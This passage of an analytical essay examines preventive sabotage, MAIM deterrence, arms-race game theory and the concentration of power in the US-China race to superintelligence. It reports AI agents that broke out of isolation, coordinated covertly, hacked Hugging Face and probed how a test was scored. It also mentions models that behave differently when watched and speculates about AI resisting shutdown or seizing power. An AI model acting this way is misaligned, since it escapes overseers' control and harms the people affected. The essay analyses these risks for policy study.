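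The condition also suggests that covert sabotage is much more likely than bombing. Sabotage might have only a 10% chance of stopping the project, but if the attacker would lose only 0.5% of L by trying it, a government that puts p at 10% should still go ahead, because 10% of 10% is 1%, which is more than 0.5%. The same government would reject an air strike that was three times as likely to work but carried a 5% chance of nuclear war.

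Doing nothing isn't the only alternative, since a government can wait for better information. Suppose that p is 10%, s is 30% and C is 2% of L. An attack now is worth 3% − 2% = 1% of L. If the government could wait until it knew for certain whether the project would lead to dominance, it would attack only in the one case in ten where the answer was yes. If the attack still had a 30% chance of working, waiting would be worth

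0.1 × (30% − 2%) = 2.8% of L,

nearly three times as much. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the chance of a successful attack falls below 12% in the meantime. A fast intelligence explosion is dangerous for this reason: it could close the opportunity to attack before anyone knew whether an attack was needed.

All this assumes that L is very large. If the rival's nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest after the leader had superintelligence, L is smaller, and so is the largest sacrifice worth making. A government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait much longer than one that doesn't.

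### Making sabotage a policy

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, would use the temptation to attack as a deterrent. They argue that a state would be in danger if a rival used superintelligence to dominate it, and also if the rival lost control of its AI. States will therefore watch each other's projects and disable any that come too close to superintelligence. In their view, data centres and AI companies are vulnerable enough for sabotage to work, so a state that foresees it will not make an open bid for dominance.

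The paper's escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. A state would start with the mildest steps so that its rival could understand the warning and stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss the ladder in advance, inspect one another's data centres with the help of AI, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

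American analysts have begun to openly discuss military strikes on Chinese AI projects. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The headline makes him sound more supportive of bombing than the passages quoted in the article do. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times still took the report as a threat. Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the idea a dangerous delusion, pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and warned that former officials at CNAS could take the idea with them if they return to government.

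Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war, and both are small countries without nuclear weapons, so the bombing is better evidence that data centres are easy to damage than that one nuclear power would attack another's data centres.

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. In both cases, a state holds back because it expects a ruinous response. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD was stable because the victim of a first strike could always retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work.

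Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can stop a project without retaliating or being identified. That is right, but their reply is less convincing when the aim is to send a warning. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the company may blame a bug and start again. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to let its rival know who did it and why, and then it can expect retaliation.

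MAIM also depends on both governments taking superintelligence seriously. Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, doubt that states have enough foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. States would therefore have the tools, but political leaders would still have to decide to use them in a way that risks war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, but notes that more influential figures in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persisted and proved wrong, China might not try to stop the United States until it was too late.

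### Can a rival see it coming?

A preventive attack needs a target and a reason to believe that time is short. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments will probably lack reliable evidence of either. Spies and satellites are best at counting chips and data centres, but a new algorithm could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. A country might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

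Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun fully automated AI research. An agency detects such a project 90% of the time, and in years without one it wrongly reports one 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

so about two alarms in three would be false. A government that attacked after each alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

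Hendrycks and Khoja say that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments would ignore the danger without MAIM. However, a false alarm is more dangerous if agencies have already prepared their attacks and leaders have promised to carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja propose more transparency as a remedy, but an inspection that shows a rival what a data centre is doing also helps it choose what to attack. Arnold similarly points out that a spy who can monitor a laboratory's progress can often steal its secrets too.

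### Where is the line?

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They reject "AGI" as too vague.

Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving a rival too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if the recursion proved too fast. They may well be right about the speed, because chips and experiments limit how fast AI research can go. But the threshold is hard to see, because companies are already handing over their research to AI gradually. An outsider could hardly tell a laboratory where AI does 90% of the work from one where it does all of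 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is weaker than Hendrycks and Khoja think, because a country that attacks a power grid knows it is being hostile and everyone can see the blackout, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not think of itself as approaching any line.

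Mazarr argues that there will be no single dangerous moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, a government would never have one obvious occasion to attack, and might never feel that it had to. But the follower could also tolerate each small advantage until the leader's total advantage was too large to reverse. His argument is reassuring only if progress is slow enough for the follower to keep up.

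### Can an attack stop a project that has copies?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether MAIM is credible. Their main reason, which Mazarr repeats, is that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites.

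Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. They also think that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These weaknesses make an AI project easier to damage than a missile submarine, but the damage wouldn't necessarily stop the project.

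The follower's task is especially hard because it has far fewer chips. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had about 15%, so China would have had to destroy four-fifths of the American total just to make the two equal. If each side had instead destroyed an amount equal to 15% of the original world total, the United States would still have had 60% of that total and China would have had nothing.

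China might do better by attacking only the few sites that can train the largest models. But copies of the weights exist elsewhere, and a company with enough chips at other sites can move a training run there. To catch up, China would need to delay the American project by at least as long as its own lag, which was probably six to ten months in 2026. A shorter delay would greatly anger the United States and still leave it ahead. The United States would have an easier task, because any delay to China would extend the American lead.

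This supports Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly. It also fits Davidson's suggestion that a leader might use sabotage to prolong its monopoly.

### Would the threat make war less likely?

MAIM could still be useful if the threat alone changed a rival's behaviour. Rehman and colleagues doubt that it would. A country loses its project whether it stops to avoid an attack or continues and is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to escape. Abecassis agrees that a determined rival wouldn't lose enough from an attack to be deterred. Mazarr adds that a country could probably prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, which would give it a reason to hurry.

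Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can help even if the rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow its research. If rivals threatened sabotage only against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, developers might choose safer ones. And a country that ignored repeated warnings would reveal that it wanted dominance. The second effect seems the most valuable, because the rival could keep its project by avoiding a recursion. But both sides would have to agree on what counts as a recursion, and the attacker would have to be able to tell that the rival isn't running one.

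The more serious worry is that the threat itself could cause a war. Rehman and his co-authors expect each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could escalate. If Washington expects Beijing to attack when American AI is close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack first. Beijing can work this out, so it has a reason to attack even earlier.

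Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with game theory. In his first model, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they sabotage each other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side therefore does better by sabotaging, whether the other side sabotages (2 instead of 1) or not (4 instead of 3). Both do so, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would have had if neither did.

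Repeating a game like this usually makes cooperation easier, because each player can punish the other's betrayal later. But in Root's model, repetition increases the competitive pressure, as do the possibility of a wonder weapon and the option to strike first. That makes sense if one round might settle the contest for good, since the loser could never punish the winner. The result depends, however, on sabotage being effective and doing little harm to the side that uses it. If sabotage usually failed and provoked damaging retaliation, using it against a cooperative rival could bring a payoff below 3, and the two sides might cooperate.

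Hendrycks and Khoja reject the complaint that MAIM is "unilateral and coercive". They regard a bid for total dominance as the coercive act, and sabotage as self-defence. They also think international opinion will come to accept this as governments understand what superintelligence could do. Their reply is about who would be to blame for a conflict. It doesn't answer the objection about a hair trigger, which is about how likely a conflict is, because even a justified policy can start a war by mistake.

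### To harden or not

The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend building more of them, spreading them out and strengthening them, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop a project. Mazarr also wants active defences and concealment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid strengthening data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

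In the condition above, hardening lowers s and raises C, which makes an attack less attractive. But it reduces the value of covert sabotage as well as bombing. A government that was sure its rival was about to achieve dominance, and had no milder way left to respond, might choose war. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this possibility for Russia, whose own AI industry is weak.

Whether the US should protect its data centres against a Chinese attack depends on how frightened Beijing already is. If Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that American AI will bring dominance, protecting the data centres should be enough to make an attack pointless. If it thinks the chance is 90%, the same construction could look like preparation for a final push to superintelligence. Protection against thieves and terrorists is worth having in either case, and it is far less alarming if it is built years before anyone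 is close to superintelligence.

### What the United States did about the bomb

The United States has twice had to decide whether to attack a rival to stop it from getting a decisive weapon. The first time was between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and it knew that the Soviet Union wanted one.

Some people proposed using the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. President Truman never adopted such a policy. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and bombing Soviet cities would not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying much of western Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In September 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for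 the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. In 1950 a major review of American strategy, NSC-68, rejected preventive war because it would be morally repugnant to Americans and because a nuclear attack probably would not force the Soviet government to surrender.

The second occasion concerned China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes and sabotage, but in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. China tested its first bomb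 a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack planned on their assumptions might have missed the most important factory.

Both cases support Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely, and the first is evidence against the scenario that worries them most, in which a state attacks to keep a monopoly. They also show how bad intelligence about a rival can be. The 1964 case is less relevant to superintelligence in one respect, because Johnson's advisers thought China's bomb would make only a modest difference (a low value of p). The advisers might have decided differently if they had thought the bomb would let China dominate the United States.

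Countries have sometimes used force to stop others from developing a technology, but they have been more willing to do so when the target could not strike back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear first strike, so a leader who bombed the other's data centres would risk far worse retaliation than Israel did. The history of sabotage is more encouraging for attackers, since the Stuxnet cyberattack did not start a war, though it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

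### Taiwan

China could slow American AI by blockading or invading Taiwan, without attacking the United States itself. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, so either move could cut off the United States' supply of new chips. It could also be part of a dispute that predates the AI race by decades, since China claims the island and has long threatened to take it by force.

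Chipmaking connects the dispute over Taiwan to competition in science and technology, which RAND's *Stabilizing US China Rivalry* treats as a separate area of dispute. American rules already stop Chinese companies from ordering their best AI chips from TSMC, so China would lose less than the United States if TSMC's factories in Taiwan closed. China could not count on capturing the factories in working order, because they need constant supplies and maintenance from American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

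A blockade would slow American AI only gradually, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the American stock of computing power would otherwise double every year. After three months without any deliveries, the United States would still have 84% of the computing power it had expected to have by then. It would have half after one year and a quarter after two. For a blockade to matter, China would have to start it long before superintelligence seemed close, when it had the least evidence that superintelligence was coming at all.

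TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and more factories there would make the United States less vulnerable. But if Beijing saw disrupting Taiwan's factories as a way to slow American AI, each new American plant would make that less effective and give Beijing a reason to act sooner. The United States might also be less willing to defend Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips, although it has other reasons to care about Taiwan.

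AI is more likely to worsen an ordinary crisis over Taiwan than to be the main cause of a war. China's leaders want the island because of nationalism and geography, and a war would put their economy and perhaps their own rule at risk. But if China stopped ships near Taiwan to punish the Taiwanese government for a speech or an arms purchase, US officials might suspect an attempt to halt American AI. They could respond by cutting off more of China's technology or sabotaging its data centres, and China's leaders might then conclude that the United States was trying to secure a decisive lead.

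## Is racing rational if the winner could lose control of its AI?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to build superintelligence first instead of attacking. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against this in *Against racing to AGI*, but they first present the case for it with a table of made-up scores. If the United States and China both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

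Those scores make the race another Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. The 0 for holding back alone matters most. To justify it, advocates of racing only have to believe that a rival's dominance is the worst thing that could happen to their country, and that holding back alone would lead to it.

These scores leave out loss of control, which would harm both countries and leave the winner no safer than the loser. This could happen even if the AI were not hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam despite having nothing against ants. They expect a superintelligence with badly chosen goals to resist being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running.

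### A worked example

How much the risk of losing control weakens the case for racing depends on how bad that outcome would be compared with losing the race. The example here simplifies a model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), and its numbers are only illustrative.

Two equally strong countries each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means going no faster than safety allows. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A country that races always beats one that pauses, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. Racing against a pausing rival is therefore worth

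0.85 − 0.15C,

which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3.

But if the rival is racing, a country does better by 0.425 if it races too, however large C is. Racing gives it half the chance of winning, so it gets 0.425 − 0.15C. If it pauses, it gets −0.15C, because the rival wins and may lose control anyway.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Trust needed to pause |
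|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.15 | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.45 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −1.08 | −1.50 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.50 | −14.15 | −14.58 | −15.00 | 3% |

The last column shows how likely the rival must be to pause before a country should pause too. This threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A country that pauses while its rival races does 0.425 worse than if it had raced, whatever the value of C. A country that races while its rival pauses does 0.15C − 0.35 worse than if it had paused, and this loss grows with C. When C is 1, the loss is negative, so a country does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause. When C is 10, each country does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

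C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race, relative to the difference between winning and losing, not how many people would die. Someone who thinks subjugation is as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and should race even at a 15% risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials could reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. But when colleagues of the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

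### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the situation already resembles the lower rows of the table. They call it a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could survive even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If a state thought a rival's dominance would be a disaster and put that payoff at −10, it would need to be at least 58% sure that its rival would hold back too. Two governments could therefore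 agree about the dangers of superintelligence but need different levels of trust to hold back, if one feared its rival more than the other did.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that both countries would prefer not to develop superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. That claim is too strong, because in the worked example a 15% risk is not enough to deter a country with a C of 2.

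They themselves give a case in which a state races despite the danger. In this case, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while not building it leaves a 20% chance that China will. If American leaders consider extinction and Chinese dominance equally bad, they will build it. But if China would also have a 10% chance of losing control if it built superintelligence, holding back leaves a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should then build only if it considers extinction less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Few people would knowingly defend a ratio that low, but an official who thinks mainly about national survival might act on one without realizing it.

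### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues' fuller model has four variables: the size of the leader's advantage, how much winning is worth compared with losing, how bad losing control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Depending on these variables, the result is one of four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they could end up either racing or pausing. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

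Safe Harmony doesn't occur in the simplified example because a country that pauses in that example has no chance against one that races. In the full model, it has some chance. If the countries are equally strong, uncertainty is low and the winner takes the whole prize, the racing country wins about 82% of the time and the pausing country 18%. Because the pausing country might win, pausing reduces the chance of a catastrophe even if the rival keeps racing. Under these assumptions, the paper's formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when C is higher.

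Subversion probably fits the United States and China best. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took equal care. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader is confident enough to slow down, which lets the follower raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by cutting corners. A lead therefore makes it easier for one country to be responsible, but it doesn't make the race as a whole safe.

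Roussel and colleagues treat the choice as a single decision, give both countries the same C, and assume that the race ends when somebody wins. They are aware of these limits, and their optimism is based on a separate claim that governments have come to take loss of control more seriously. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in late 2023. The polls are good evidence of what voters think, but weaker evidence of what the people who make policy think. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

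Philip Root's basic game at RAND, which leaves out these risks, leads to mutual sabotage. When Root lets the risks of misuse, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation build up over time, conditions for cooperation can appear. According to Roussel and colleagues, another RAND model, in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allows for both kinds of game. It also includes what states gain from AI during the race and what they believe about its costs and timing.

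### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The formal study of this problem began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The danger increases as the teams know more about one another's progress.

A small version of the model shows why. Two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that it avoids disaster. Each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both do best by choosing a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

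If both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a care level of 0.1, because if it took more care, the other team could take less and win. The chance of disaster is then 90%. The average gap between two random capabilities is one-third, so the chance of disaster across many races is about 67%. Knowing the capabilities makes the average race more dangerous, although it makes a race safer when the leader is more than 0.5 ahead.

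The percentages depend on the assumption that teams hate each other that much, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible. A laboratory that is unsure how close its competitors are may take a few extra weeks to test a model, while one that knows a competitor is two weeks behind may not. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's suggestion, in her volume with colleagues, that governments should see one another's test results. It is less of a problem for inspections that show only whether a rival is following safety rules, not how soon it could finish.

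### How large is the risk?

The 15% in these examples comes from Roussel and colleagues, who base it on surveys of researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction in these surveys is often about 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. 15% is a reasonable choice from that range, but it isn't a measured average.

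Small changes in the risk of losing control can change whether racing is tempting. If racing carries a 5% risk, racing against a rival that pauses is tempting for any C below 9, but if the risk is 30%, it is tempting only when C is below about 0.7.

Another problem with the surveys is that respondents estimate how likely AI is to go badly, while a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much racing would add to that risk. The example assumes that a careful project is completely safe. If careful development instead carried a 10% risk and racing a 15% risk, racing against a careful rival would be tempting up to a C of 8 instead of 2.3. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, however slowly they build it, would see little benefit in a slower race and should want no superintelligence at all.

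Events in 2026 gave some direct evidence of how hard AI is to control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and METR thought its main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

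Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. The incident also shows that agents can work together in ways their developer did not plan or immediately notice. It does not show that they had lasting ambitions or would have resisted a shutdown, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. A superintelligence might be harder to catch and stop, but no one can estimate how much harder from a case in which people regained control.

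One way to weigh the incident is to ask how much more likely it would be if current methods of control were going to fail. Someone who put the chance of failure at 15% and thought the incident twice as likely if the methods were going to fail should raise that estimate to about 26%, which would lower the threshold for C in the example from 2.3 to about 0.9. Someone who thought it only slightly more likely should hardly change their estimate. Reassuring evidence can also be weak, because the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

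In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a product for safety, even when it has close competitors. It is weaker evidence of restraint in a race to superintelligence, because a company can cancel a release and still let the model do research.

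### How good is the prize?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning is worth as much as racers think. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, so finishing first by a small margin might not bring dominance.

They doubt that a leader could keep such a lead. People in the field generally rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. An intelligence explosion could create the lead quickly, but it would leave less time to check each new system. If the leader lost control of its AI along the way, no country would have a decisive advantage.

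They think solving the technical problem of control would remove only part of the danger, and they list five kinds of catastrophe. An AI could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient one to do so. Fear of a rival's AI could start a preventive war. Society could break down under repeated disruptions, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. If each catastrophe independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

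For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the racer's scores. A mutual race falls from 2 to 1, and racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

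Their argument is better than their table, though. If being first doesn't bring dominance, then coming second isn't a disaster, and the country that holds back alone should get more than 0. If it gets 2, restraint does as well as racing when the rival holds back and better when the rival races. They also concede that extinction might be much worse than they scored it. Advocates of racing can't easily accept that winning may not bring dominance and still fear losing, because the value of winning and the danger of losing both depend on how much power the winner would have.

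### What advocates of racing can reply

If a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, some risk of losing control may be unavoidable, and the leader's restraint would then achieve little, as in the worked example where the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing gives the other a reason to follow. In 2026, Beijing had not concentrated its computing power in a single national project, which supports their argument.

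A better reply is that the risk depends on who wins. Suppose that an American project would have a 10% chance of losing control and a Chinese one 30%. If the United States stays out, the risk is 30%. If it races and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 20%, so an American who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should want to race. But if competition makes both sides careless and adds 15 percentage points to each country's risk, the average becomes 35%, and staying out is safer. The argument for racing therefore needs evidence that American developers would be much more careful than Chinese ones even in a close race, and the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that.

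Aschenbrenner's third argument is that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. It could slow down at the most dangerous stage, use its best AI to study how to control the next one, and then offer its rival a safety agreement from a position of strength. OpenAI had a similar plan to build an automated safety researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. The plan has some merit, because some safety problems may not appear until systems become more capable, and AI could do a lot of research in a few months.

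However, a developer with a six-month lead can delay for at most six months before the follower catches up, no matter how fast research is moving, unless the follower slows down too. The leader also has to be willing to use that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the AI's abilities stay below the level that its developers know how to handle. Tests can show developers when they are about to cross that line, but this helps only if they can stop, and racing makes stopping harder. Racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

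Katzke and Futerman find a deeper problem in Aschenbrenner's position. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since slow progress would give rivals time to respond, but AI is also hardest to control when progress is very rapid. They are surely right that losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic. Their claim that rapid progress makes this more likely is less certain, because safety research might speed up too. Someone who expects that can consistently believe that one side could gain a decisive lead and still control its AI. But they are betting that safety research will keep pace with rapid capabilities research, with little time to recover if it falls behind.

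Even a country that decides to race has a reason to help its rival avoid disaster. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example, suppose both countries race and one finds a safety method that cuts its risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. The rival wins half the time, so sharing the method would lower the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.025C to the country that shares it. But a method for making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful, so the leader might be giving away part of its advantage.

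### Who would control the winner's AI?

If the United States won the race and kept control of its AI, some group of people would be giving the AI its instructions. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that an AI able to overwhelm other great powers would also give its controllers an advantage over every institution at home, including the armed forces and the police. Congress could hold hearings and courts could issue rulings, but neither could make the controllers obey.

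Rulers today depend on many other people. A president who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some would refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for about eighty years without becoming dictators, but they cannot use those weapons to run a ministry, watch opponents or police a city.

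Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence might have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. This would help prevent a coup, since an AI that always obeys is the ideal tool for one. But it conflicts with the usual aim of keeping AI under control, because an AI that can refuse its operators might also refuse a legitimate correction. Developers would have to make it disobey in the right cases and only those, which is probably harder than making it obedient.

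A race would concentrate power further by encouraging governments to merge projects and keep them secret. Harry Truman was vice-president while the Manhattan Project was under way, but he learned its details only after he became president. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the more hopeful of its two endings, a committee of 10 to 20 people holds power after the American victory. Several competing laboratories, with independent inspectors and outside access to their most capable models, would spread power more widely. They would also be easier to spy on and slower to coordinate, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to do without them.

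The risk of dictatorship at home lowers the value of winning. If one in five controlled victories by a racing country ended in a dictatorship that its citizens thought as bad as losing, racing alone in the worked example would be worth 0.68 − 0.15C, and would be tempting only if C were below 1.2. But the country's leaders would make the decision, and a leader who expected to control the AI personally might count the concentration of power as a benefit. That leader could have good reasons to race even when the country did not.

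## Could Washington and Beijing stop short of a decisive lead?

Either government could respond to its rival's progress without racing or attacking. The leader could slow down and use its lead to work on safety, or try to convince the follower that it will never use superintelligence to conquer anyone. The two governments could agree on a limit and let inspectors check that both sides comply. Either could also make itself harder to defeat.

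| Approach | What it asks of the leader | What it asks of the follower | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Slow down, but by no more than its lead | Nothing | The lead never seems large enough, or it frightens the follower |
| Restraint | Make conquest difficult or costly for itself | Hold off from attacking | The follower doesn't believe it |
| Verified limit | Stop at an agreed level and admit inspectors | The same | Somebody hides chips, or better software gets round the limit |
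| Resilience | Protect its AI industry and armed forces | Nothing, though it can do the same | AI improves faster than the defences |

### Slowing down inside the lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that American companies should control how fast AI advances. He thinks they can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows, because if they slowed further, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between the companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

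A leader that is eight months ahead could stop completely for eight months before the follower caught up. If it kept working at half speed, its lead would last 16 months, and at three-quarters speed it would last 32. The lead might last even longer, because some of the follower's progress may come from copying the leader's models, and it would have less to copy if the leader slowed down.
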